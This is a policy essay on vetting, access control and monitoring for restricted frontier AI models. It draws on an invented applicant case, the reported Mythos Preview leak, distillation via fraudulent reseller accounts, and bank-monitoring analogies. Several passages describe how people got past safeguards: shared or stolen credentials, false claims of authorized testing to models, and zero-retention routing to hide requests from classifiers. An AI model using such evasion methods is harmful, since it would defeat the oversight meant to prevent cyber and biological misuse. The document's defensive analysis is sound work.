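Under this proposal, the developer has to vouch for the institution. Feldman and colleagues suggest checking whether it has a biosafety committee, receives federal research funding and has followed the rules in the past. They would set stricter requirements for more dangerous models but leave the details to each developer. A reviewer can check some of this in public records. US funders publish their grants, and since June 2025 the National Institutes of Health has required the institutions it oversees to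 post their biosafety committees' minutes, which a reviewer could use to check whether the committee meets. These signs are less helpful for a private company with no federal grants, or for an institute in a country that publishes neither grants nor minutes.

Feldman and colleagues offer the select-agent program as a precedent, but their scheme would copy only part of it. In that program, the FBI screens the people and federal inspectors visit the laboratories, and these checks may catch a careless institution's mistakes. Under voluntary vouching, the developer would have little besides its own monitoring to catch them. Feldman and colleagues do suggest that the government could vet individual researchers for the riskiest models, but they concede that this would be the hardest part to set up.

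What the institution loses if it vouches for the wrong person also matters. Feldman and colleagues would remove access from institutions that repeatedly vouch for problem users or fail to deal with misconduct. OpenAI's biology terms require the customer to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the customer's access in violation of the terms. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt.

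These penalties should matter to a university with a reputation and an endowment, but they do little to a front company, whose owners can close it and start another. The paper acknowledges that well-resourced states could set up such fronts. The threat of penalties therefore works best on institutions that were already fairly trustworthy, and the developer has to investigate unfamiliar ones itself.

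A developer would also find it hard to carry out a threat to remove a whole university's access, because it would punish hundreds of scientists who did nothing wrong and lose a customer. The university would know that, so smaller penalties are more believable. The developer could stop accepting new people from the department concerned and recheck those it had already admitted. It could reserve full removal for an institution that hides the problem or lets it happen again.

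Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor independent researchers and other people without an affiliation, and take responsibility for them. They also count an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a signal of risk, which seems unfair to many applicants. A university's lawyers might refuse because sponsorship brings liability and no benefit, and a researcher who has just moved to a new country might not know anyone to ask. A developer would do better to treat a refusal as missing evidence and, if the institution knows the applicant, to ask why it refused.

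The developer could also check unaffiliated applicants directly. This costs more per person, but probably few of them need the most dangerous biological abilities. According to the paper, most biological designs need laboratory testing before they are useful in practice, and that usually requires an institution or a formal collaboration. A computational biologist working alone could name the laboratory that will test the designs, and the reviewer could call it.

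### Checking one application

In this invented example, a penetration-testing firm called Fernhollow Security applies for a tier like Red Team Access. It has 11 staff and no accreditation, so it submits a 26-month-old business registration, a website, two testers' certifications, a redacted test report and a reference from a regional hospital group. The head of testing applies from a company email address.

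The reviewer first checks the official company register, which takes about five minutes. The name, number and address match, but the filing history shows that every director changed four months ago. There may be an innocent explanation, but Fernhollow's age is now weak evidence about the people who run it. The reviewer asks who owns the firm and checks those names against sanctions lists. In Britain the register would usually name the owners, but many US state registers don't. Registration by itself proves little, since undercover investigators working for Congress once obtained a federal license for radioactive materials in the name of a company that existed only on paper.

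Next, the reviewer looks up both certificate numbers on the examining body's website, and both are genuine. The examining body can't confirm where the testers work now, so the reviewer calls one of Fernhollow's directors, using a number from a public source, and asks whether both testers are on the staff and whether the firm has approved the application. The company email address doesn't settle this, because Harris would have had one too. The director confirms everything, though a director of a fraudulent firm would do the same.

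That makes the hospital reference the most valuable item in the file, because it comes from outside Fernhollow. It is also fairly easy to fake. The application gives a mobile number for the hospital group's "IT manager". The reviewer ignores that number, looks up the group's main switchboard and asks for the head of security. Clients often treat security tests as confidential, so the reviewer has already asked Fernhollow to tell the hospital group to expect a call. The reviewer asks only whether Fernhollow tested the group's systems, roughly when, and who authorized the test.

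The hospital's head of security remembers Fernhollow, but only for a training course. As far as anyone there knows, the firm has never tested the hospital's systems.

Fernhollow might still be honest. A larger security company could have won the contract and hired Fernhollow to do part of it, so the hospital might never have heard of Fernhollow. The reviewer asks Fernhollow for the contract and the name of the person who authorized the test, without revealing what the hospital said. If Fernhollow names a main contractor, the reviewer calls that company too, again through its switchboard. If Fernhollow withdraws the reference and offers a different client, the reviewer should refuse the application and keep both versions on file.

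Fernhollow shouldn't get a lower tier while it answers. Granting one during a review, as Anthropic does for applicants who qualify, makes sense when evidence for the higher tier is late or incomplete. Here the reviewer has reason to think some of the evidence is false, which casts doubt on everything else the firm submitted.

If the main contractor confirms the story and forwards the hospital's written authorization, the review will have taken two lookups, three calls and perhaps 90 minutes of work over several days. A front company with real testers and real clients would have passed it too. Before approving Fernhollow, the reviewer should record which kinds of systems it says it will test and for whom, so that the staff who later monitor the account can compare its activity with those claims.

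## Keeping approved access from being shared, resold or stolen

Suppose the main contractor confirms Fernhollow's story and the firm gets access. Two months later, one of its testers lends the account to a friend at another company for an evening, and the friend uses it to break into a network that neither of them has permission to access. The reviewer made no mistake, because every document was genuine and the friend never applied.

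This is diversion, and vetting can't prevent it, because anyone who holds an approved user's password or API key can use the model.

Stricter vetting can make diversion more tempting, because people who are refused still want the model and can borrow or buy an approved account without faking anything.

Most sharing is probably innocent. A team with 75 seats might hire a 76th tester who shares a colleague's login, or a contractor might borrow one to finish a job. A developer still has to stop it, because nobody will notice a thief using an account that several people routinely share.

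### The Mythos Preview incident

The best-known case involved Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most restricted model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and were still using it about two weeks later.

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported.

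| Question | Anthropic's statement | Bloomberg's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders get in? | It was investigating a report that they had | Yes, a handful of forum members |
| Where? | In a third-party vendor's environment | The same, through the access of a member who worked for a contractor |
| For how long? | Not stated | From launch day until at least April 21 |
| What did they do? | Not stated | Harmless tasks, no cyberattacks |

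Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes the tasks. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the incident went beyond the vendor's system, according to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the group also provided screenshots and live demonstrations. A live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but weaker evidence of what they had used it for, since people who wanted to seem harmless would choose a harmless task to demonstrate.

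Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so the public still doesn't know which vendor was involved, how many requests the group made or whether anyone noticed before Bloomberg called.

The published reports suggest that some controls were missing or too weak. Getting into the vendor's environment seems to have been most of what was needed to reach the model. A safer design checks every request against a list of people approved by name for that model, and so refuses a contractor hired for other work. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from a British defense think tank, recommends giving outside evaluators only the access their task needs, and only for a limited time. That advice applies to any vendor. Someone could also have compared the accounts in use each day with the list of approved people, which is easiest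 on launch day, when the list is short.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had approved only a few dozen companies, but Lindner thought thousands of people inside them probably had access. Even if each of 2,000 people had only an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 86%.

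Even suspected diversion can have serious consequences. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*) that the US export order of June 2026 came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti couldn't establish which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks about the order.

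Days before the order, the White House had asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, over alleged ties to China. Anthropic had just admitted the company to Project Glasswing, but immediately complied with the request. Tom's Hardware notes that SK Telecom earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024. None of these accounts contains evidence that the carrier passed its access to anyone.

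A developer in this position needs records showing who used each account, from which network and when. These records might not have changed the government's mind, but without them a developer can only assert that its partners are trustworthy.

### Fraudulent accounts and the resale market

Nobody is known to have paid for the Mythos access, but there is a large market for access to ordinary models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies were doing this for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often distill their own models legitimately, but these companies had no permission to distill Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer commercially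 in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to political questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans |

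The companies got access through commercial resellers, which run large numbers of accounts and forward their customers' requests. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts open at the same time and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

Almost none of the individual requests looked suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which thousands of honest customers might write. Anthropic recognized the campaigns by what the accounts had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax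 moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In a June 10 letter reported by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running a later, larger campaign, using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so a daily limit on each account would have caught very little of it.

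Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters, and none of the three companies accused in February appears to have answered publicly. Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying data, so outsiders can't check which company was behind which accounts. Anthropic also had something to gain from the accusation. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, noted that the timing matched a debate in Washington over chip exports, according to TechInformed. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. These are good reasons to be careful about Anthropic's motives, but they cast little doubt on the resellers' existence, because journalists and researchers have found them independently.

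An occupant of a Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that these resellers advertise openly and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found prices as low as 10% of the official rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*.

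Resellers can charge so little because some use stolen credentials or free trial credits, split one subscription among several customers, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. They also sell records of customers' prompts and the model's answers. Lawfare lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among the buyers, so demand doesn't come only from rival labs. Anthropic tightened some of its checks in February, but the market was still growing quickly in October, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

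These were all ordinary accounts whose holders nobody had vetted for access to restricted capabilities, so the campaigns don't show that a trusted-access program failed. A reseller couldn't fit 20,000 accounts into a tier with 25 or 75 users per organization. Replacing a banned account would also be much harder, since each new one would need another verified person or firm.

But one vetted account could still carry requests from many outsiders, and a criminal who wants a single working exploit needs far fewer exchanges than a company training a model. Anthropic also found that fraudsters most often exploited its programs for schools, startups and security researchers, where it has since strengthened verification. Those programs made allowances for particular groups of users, much as a trusted-access program does. A developer should therefore link accounts across all its programs by payment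 method, device and timing, since a reseller that Anthropic catches under a startup discount may also have applied for Defense Access.

### Chip smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smugglers have had four years to adapt. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That wide range shows how little anyone knows about where chips go after a sale. The Financial Times separately estimated that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been sold on China's black market, a figure repeated in The Blaze's *$1B worth of cutting-edge AI chips from NVIDIA sold* (2025).

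Smugglers buy the chips through shell companies, ship them through third countries and make false statements about who will use them. The Justice Department described all three methods in cases it announced in 2025 and 2026.

| Case | What prosecutors described | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California (August 2025) | Shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, with payment from Hong Kong and China | Comparing the payer with the stated recipient |
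| Janford Realtor, Florida (November 2025) | A company that bought chips but had never handled a property sale | Asking why a real-estate firm needed them |
| Hao Global, Texas (December 2025) | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported under false paperwork; the owner pleaded guilty | Confirming the order with the named end user |
| Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro (March 2026) | About $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, many of which went on to China | Checking that the installed servers were running |

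In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants had dummy servers set up for inspectors to find. The inspectors were doing an end-use check, which verifies after approval that the buyer is keeping the goods where it said it would and using them as declared. Counting boxes in a warehouse is a poor way to do this check because the buyer controls what the inspector sees.

The Commerce Department can't inspect many warehouses anyway. It completed about 1,500 end-use checks in the 2023 fiscal year across every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2025, according to the CNAS researchers, it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, though much of the suspected smuggling passed through there.

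A Chinese company can use chips without smuggling them in by renting time on them in another country over the internet. In a report, the House Select Committee on China lists reliance on foreign cloud computing among the weaknesses of China's AI industry, and says gaps in policy and enforcement have kept the US from fully exploiting those weaknesses.

The rules have changed several times in response. In October 2023 Commerce extended its license requirement to companies based in China, wherever they operate, and to more than 40 other countries, to make it harder to route chips through them. A broader rule issued in January 2025 would have capped chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it that May and instead published a list of warning signs of diversion. In January 2026 Commerce began considering licenses to export some fairly advanced chips to China, including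 one of the models in the Texas case. The same month, the House passed a bill to bring remote use of controlled chips under the export rules.

Lawmakers have so far given model access less attention. CNAS (2026) lists distillation alongside chip smuggling and remote use of foreign hardware as ways for Chinese developers to catch up. But Osmonbekov (2026) reported that in June the export controls didn't cover unauthorized distillation at scale, so developers trying to protect their models had to rely largely on their own terms of service and controls.

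AI developers have a great advantage over chip exporters. Once a chip has left the warehouse, its maker usually can't tell who is using it. But every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the developer can check the user's authority each time and cut off a diverted account in seconds. The developer loses some of this advantage when the model is offered on other companies' platforms.

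### Limiting who can use an approved account

A named seat lets one listed person use the model, and a cap limits how many seats an organization can have. At the 1-in-1,000 risk used above, the chance of a leak in a year is about 2.5% for an organization with 25 users and 7% for one with 75. Caps do much less for the program as a whole, because a hundred organizations with 75 users each add up to 7,500 users, and a leak somewhere becomes almost certain. At that scale, the main benefit of named seats is that the developer can trace a leak to one person and suspend that person without cutting off the whole organization.

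Administrators should count toward the cap on seats too, because they can usually give themselves access. Anthropic counts every administrator in its developer console this way. It also requires outside testing firms to apply for themselves instead of using their client's approval. Otherwise, the client could add people whose employer Anthropic had never examined.

A cap counts accounts, so five people who share one login still use one seat. OpenAI requires individual users to have hardware keys, which makes sharing a login less convenient. A developer can also look for signs of sharing without reading prompts, such as an account that is active on two continents at once or in use for 20 hours a day. Long hours are a reason to question the user but not to suspend the account, because an honest user may have AI agents working through the night.

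Software usually signs in with an API key, which works for anybody who copies it. Keys leak easily, for example when a programmer leaves one in code that other people can read. If keys expire after seven days, as Anthropic requires for Defense Access, a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. Expiry makes an old key found in a forgotten file useless, but it doesn't stop a thief who still has access to the firm's key storage, because the thief can take the next key. A week is also plenty of time to write an exploit.

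Anthropic is therefore getting rid of stored keys. Red Team Access and Specialized Access already require an organization to turn them off in the console, and Defense Access will require this from December 15, 2026. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which the system that runs the customer's software confirms the software's identity, and the software receives a temporary credential that expires soon afterward. This leaves no long-lasting secret in a file for someone to copy, but an intruder who takes over the approved system can still use the model from there.

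If the developer accepts requests only from network addresses the organization has registered, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, a thief with a stolen credential also has to get inside the organization's network to use it. This would not stop someone who controls an approved computer remotely, as the North Korean IT workers controlled their laptops, because the requests would come from a registered address.

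Anthropic's two higher tiers require outbound network controls, which limit what an organization's own computers can connect to. Well-configured controls can block the connections that remote-control software depends on. But applicants only attest that they have these controls, so Anthropic would need to ask for the configuration or have someone test it to know that they work.

### Keeping restricted work separate

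Companies usually have many more AI users than security testers. If approval applied to the whole company, everyone in marketing would get capabilities they don't need, and a thief could steal access from any of them. In its developer console, Anthropic applies approval only to workspaces that an administrator selects, and never to the default one. A new employee therefore gets no restricted access unless somebody grants it. Anthropic advises organizations with several access tiers to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account.

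Anthropic's Team plans are an exception. Approval covers every user on the plan, including anyone who joins later, and Defense Access has no default limit on the number of users. Team plans can get only the lowest tier, which reduces the danger, but a small company could easily give access to a temporary bookkeeper without meaning to. Anthropic could avoid this by requiring Team administrators to name the users who get access, as administrators on its larger plans do.

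Separation also matters when an approved firm serves customers. A product that passes customers' prompts to the model and returns the answers works much like the resellers in Beijing. The developer sees one approved firm, no matter who is typing. Even an honest firm may not know who some of its customers are.

Anthropic guards against this by requiring separate approval to serve customers. Each service or product needs its own application, with a security contact and the name of a company officer who approves it. Firms can apply to offer defensive products in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the program, which makes the rule clear to firms that intend to comply. Because dishonest firms won't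 apply, the developer still has to look for any single account whose requests seem to come from many unrelated businesses.

### Finding out quickly when access leaks

The 24-hour reporting rule in OpenAI's biology program does not prevent incidents by itself, but it could make them much shorter. If Bloomberg's dates are right, the Mythos group had access for about two weeks. A vendor that noticed on the first day and reported within 24 hours would have cut that to perhaps two days.

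A customer will report stolen access only if it notices the theft and is willing to tell the developer. OpenAI's terms give customers some reason to keep quiet, because a customer may have to cover third parties' losses from misuse of its access and could lose that access. A developer can make reporting more likely by promising in advance that a prompt, honest report won't by itself lead to removal, but that concealment will. It should also provide a phone number that someone answers at night. When a report comes in, the developer should suspend the affected credential before investigating, since making an honest user wait until the next morning to regain access does little harm.

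Contractors, including the developer's own, also need regular audits. In a basic audit, the developer uses its own logs to list every account that used the restricted model in the past month, then asks the vendor to match each one to a current worker, a task and an end date. The developer closes any account the vendor can't match. The audit should start from the developer's logs because the vendor's list won't include accounts that nobody knows about.

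An access program can use the same method for its own version of end-use checks. Suppose 200 organizations have access and outsiders are using accounts at 10 of them. If the developer checks 20 organizations at random each quarter, it has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the 10. Any particular organization has only a 10% chance of being checked, so the developer should also check those with unusual sign-ins or a recent change of owner.

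For each organization, the developer could pick three active users from its logs and ask for a short video call that day. A reviewer would confirm that each caller is the person who holds the seat, then ask what they have used the model for and for whom. This would take perhaps two hours per organization, or about 40 hours a quarter for the sample of 20. The dummy servers are the reason for the developer to choose the users from the logs and give little notice. If the organization chooses who takes the call, it will send someone who can answer the questions.

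## Monitoring use after approval

Before approving Fernhollow, the reviewer recorded which kinds of systems the firm said it would test and for whom. After approval, the developer can compare that record with the account's activity. If Fernhollow said it would test hospital websites but spends a week on control equipment for power stations, the developer should ask why.

### Comparing use with the declared purpose

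The developer records each user's declared purpose at approval, runs software that looks for activity outside it, and sends any mismatch to a human reviewer. Feldman and colleagues give an example from biology. Two researchers use a model to produce sequences that resemble viral proteins, and the system flags both. One declared a project to develop an influenza vaccine, so a reviewer confirms that the sequences fit the project and lets the work continue. The other declared a study of mitochondrial genomes, which gives no obvious reason to produce viral proteins, so the reviewer investigates further.

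Their scheme also adds up weaker signals over time, such as repeated flagged outputs, and starts a review when the total passes a threshold. The system can withhold a flagged output in the meantime, but only a person can suspend the user. Leaving suspension to a person is sensible, because the mitochondrial researcher may have recently joined a vaccine project.

The comparison is only as good as the record. Anthropic asks applicants to describe what their team does and how they will use Claude, and an answer like "security research" would fit almost anything the account did later. A reviewer should turn such an answer into specific entries before approving anyone. Fernhollow's might look like this:

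| Declared | Mismatch | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests hospital websites and office networks | A week of work on power-station equipment | A new client |
| About ten tests a year | Forty unrelated networks in a month | One client with many subsidiaries |
| Written permission before each test | A target that no client on file owns | A client's supplier runs the system |

Users also need an easy way to update their stated purpose before they start something new. Reviewers should ask more questions about an update submitted the day after a flag than about one submitted a week before it.

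Comparing an account's use with its declared purpose should catch many thieves, who usually don't know what the owner declared. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group who used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The comparison works much less well against an applicant who planned the misuse from the start, since that person will declare a purpose that covers it. Somebody who wants viral proteins to do harm will say they are working on a vaccine, which is another reason to insist on a named project at approval.

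Customers can compare use with what was approved more precisely than the developer can, because they know exactly which systems a client has authorized them to test. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises organizations whose AI agents can take sensitive security actions to check each action against the approved scope before the agent carries it out. It also advises them to refuse unauthorized actions, pause ambiguous ones until a person approves them, and keep logs. These checks protect an honest firm from a careless employee or an agent that exceeds its approved scope, but a dishonest firm can switch them off.

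### Why approved users are harder to monitor

A request for a working exploit is a warning sign when it comes from an ordinary user, but a penetration tester might make several in a day as part of the job.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The strongest marker of a high score was lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. But penetration testers also move through networks, because their clients want to know how far an intruder could get, so the best warning sign among ordinary accounts is routine in a tier like Red Team Access. The main difference is whether the network's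 owner agreed to the test, and the developer can't learn that from the prompts alone.

The most dangerous account holders didn't necessarily use more techniques than others. One espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its AI agents carried out long sequences of steps with little human direction. Honest testers are building agents that do the same, so this sign will probably become less useful too.

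Approval also removes many of the usual blocks. When a classifier blocks an ordinary user's request, it also alerts the developer. An approved user may get an answer to the same request, and monitoring can then only flag the request after the model has answered.

Approved users still face some blocks, and attempts to get past them can indicate misuse. For example, an approved tester has little reason to keep asking for help with extortion. But a single block is weak evidence of misuse, since Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards will still stop some permitted work.

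### False claims to be a security tester

Several offenders in developers' threat reports claimed to be security professionals, but no developer appears to have published a count. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes the best-known case. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state claimed to work for legitimate security firms on defensive testing. AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic eventually detected the attackers because they kept going for so long, and then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

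In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who attacked at least 17 organizations under the pretense of authorized testing. Google reported that November that users linked to state hacking groups had posed as students and researchers.

Some offenders have partly genuine credentials. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an attacker who had broken into and extorted two companies and claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. If that is true, the attacker could have shown a reviewer real proof of security work. Another operation targeted about fifty organizations. Two of its operators were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company.

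Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel, so they can't show how common such claims are. They also come almost entirely from its less restricted models. Only one case in the September report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case was illicit distillation.

Most of these offenders made their claims to a model that had no way of checking them. A trusted-access program can check claims against its file on each user. If an approved tester tells the model that a bank has authorized a test, monitoring software can look for that bank among the clients the tester's firm has declared and send the conversation to a reviewer if it isn't there.

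### Keeping enough data to see a pattern

People can spread harmful work over many sessions and accounts so that no single request reveals it. The developer can counter this by linking related sessions and accounts and analyzing them together, which requires keeping the text for a while.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its most capable models, including the public Fable models. According to the company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read this text by default. If automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. After 30 days the system deletes the text, unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

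An Anthropic investigation from May 2026 shows how users can evade monitoring through a service that doesn't retain data. Anthropic's classifier had blocked requests for help with a grant application for work to enhance a mosquito-borne virus. The application gave the impression that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, which helped persuade Anthropic to investigate further. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid their requests by using a zero-data-retention service, which stores nothing after answering. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. It concludes that advanced biology access requires evidence about the user and their institution, as well as retained data, because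 a classifier can't determine intent.

Keeping the text for thirty days would cover most of the campaigns with published durations, including the three-week use of the stolen key and a hacktivist's month of attacks, but not a project spread over half a year. For longer projects, the developer could keep a short summary of each approved account after deleting the text, listing the types of work, the targets and the number of flags. Even the summary would be sensitive, since it would show which companies a testing firm had been attacking for its clients.

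### Customers who want nothing stored

Many organizations object to retention for good reasons. Law firms hold privileged documents, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain people may read. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Security testers' prompts can describe unfixed flaws in a client's network, so anyone who stole the logs could learn how to break in.

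In its cyber program, Anthropic lets organizations that already have a retention exemption keep it temporarily for internal work. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company can withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse, and the classifiers that check requests in real time stay on.

Anthropic's cyber program normally requires human review of flags, which Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support. For now, only organizations with an exemption from data retention can use the program on Bedrock, so Anthropic doesn't keep the text of any approved user there.

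Both companies are trying to replace exemptions with customer-controlled storage. On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing and presented it as a way to keep offering zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered on September 1. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks.

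| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | A small group of Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's temporary exemption | Anthropic doesn't keep it | Nobody at Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI |

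In both new systems, automated software still looks for patterns across many requests, but the systems differ in what the developer learns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert, but not the text, and can restrict access on that basis. Under Anthropic's system, flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* doesn't say what the company would do if a customer ignored a flag.

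Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is honest and the problem is a thief or a rogue employee. A bank's security team wants to know that somebody has stolen its key, and it can investigate faster than Anthropic could. But if the customer is a front company, the flag warns the offender. I would limit this option to organizations that the developer has good independent reasons to believe are honest, and still ask them to report their findings within a few days. The developer could also pick a few flags at random each quarter and ask the customer to show it the conversations on a call, without handing over a copy.

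OpenAI already requires Private Safety Processing for any project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention, according to its help page. Anthropic's system was not yet available when the company introduced Mythos 5.2 in November, so it let eligible cyber customers keep their existing exemptions for that model.

Storing less data can also mean more interruptions. OpenAI may block individual suspicious requests from zero-retention customers, in addition to the limits it applies to everyone whose activity passes a threshold. Those limits can last seven days, and how many people they affect depends on whether the customer gives each user a separate identifier. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend one person after human review and warnings, rather than possibly suspending the whole organization. A program could reasonably require these identifiers for approval.

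### What banks' monitoring catches

Banks have monitored customers for decades, and their results should lower expectations for monitoring AI use. A bank's software checks payments against a set of rules and what the bank knows about the customer, and raises an alert when something doesn't fit. An analyst dismisses most alerts and passes the rest to an investigator, who decides whether the bank should send the government a suspicious activity report.

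In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Those figures suggest roughly one inquiry for every 625 alerts. The institute had an interest in showing that the system was wasteful, and investigators also search the reports without contacting the bank. But Europol similarly estimated in 2017 that European authorities investigated only about 10% of the reports they received.

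Authorities recover very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated that EU countries finally confiscated 1.1% of criminal proceeds. These estimates are rough because nobody knows the total amount of criminal money, and they leave out crimes that monitoring deterred.

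An AI developer has some advantages over a bank. It can read what a user asked for if it has kept the text, while a bank often sees little more than an amount and two names. It can also ask the user about flagged activity and learn whether the flag was right. US banks can't tell customers that they have filed a report, and they seldom hear what happened to it. A developer should still plan for its monitoring to miss a good deal.

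TD Bank's monitoring missed most transactions because the bank had never included them. According to the US Justice Department, the bank's software left 92% of transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The unmonitored transactions included most checks and electronic transfers within the United States. Executives had kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew, and the monitoring program barely changed between 2014 and 2022. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

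An auditor who tested TD Bank's software only on the transactions it received could have found that it worked well and missed the transactions it never received. An access program's monitoring could have the same gap, because approved users reach models through apps, coding tools, APIs and other companies' clouds, and some of them have retention exemptions. The developer can measure the gap by comparing its billing records with its monitoring records. If customers paid for a million restricted requests last month and the monitor processed 700,000, someone has to find the other 300,000. The developer should repeat the comparison whenever it releases a model or adds a cloud partner.

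### How many reviewers a program needs

Suppose a program has 1,000 approved users and its software raises 300 flags a week. A reviewer needs ten minutes to read each flag beside the user's file, or 50 hours a week for all of them. One flag in ten needs a proper investigation, including a call to the customer, and each investigation takes 90 minutes, which adds 45 hours. If a reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on reviews after training, meetings and record-keeping, the program needs just over three reviewers, so it should hire four.

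Four people can't cover nights and weekends, though, because keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes nearly six reviewers. In the most urgent cases, a program this small could let software suspend an account until a reviewer can look at it in the morning.

The workload depends mostly on how well the software uses the declared purposes. If 400 users are penetration testers who each request 20 exploits a week, and the software flags every request, it raises 8,000 flags a week. Spending ten minutes on each would take 44 reviewers. If the software flags only exploits for systems outside a tester's declared work, the number of flags might fall to a few hundred.

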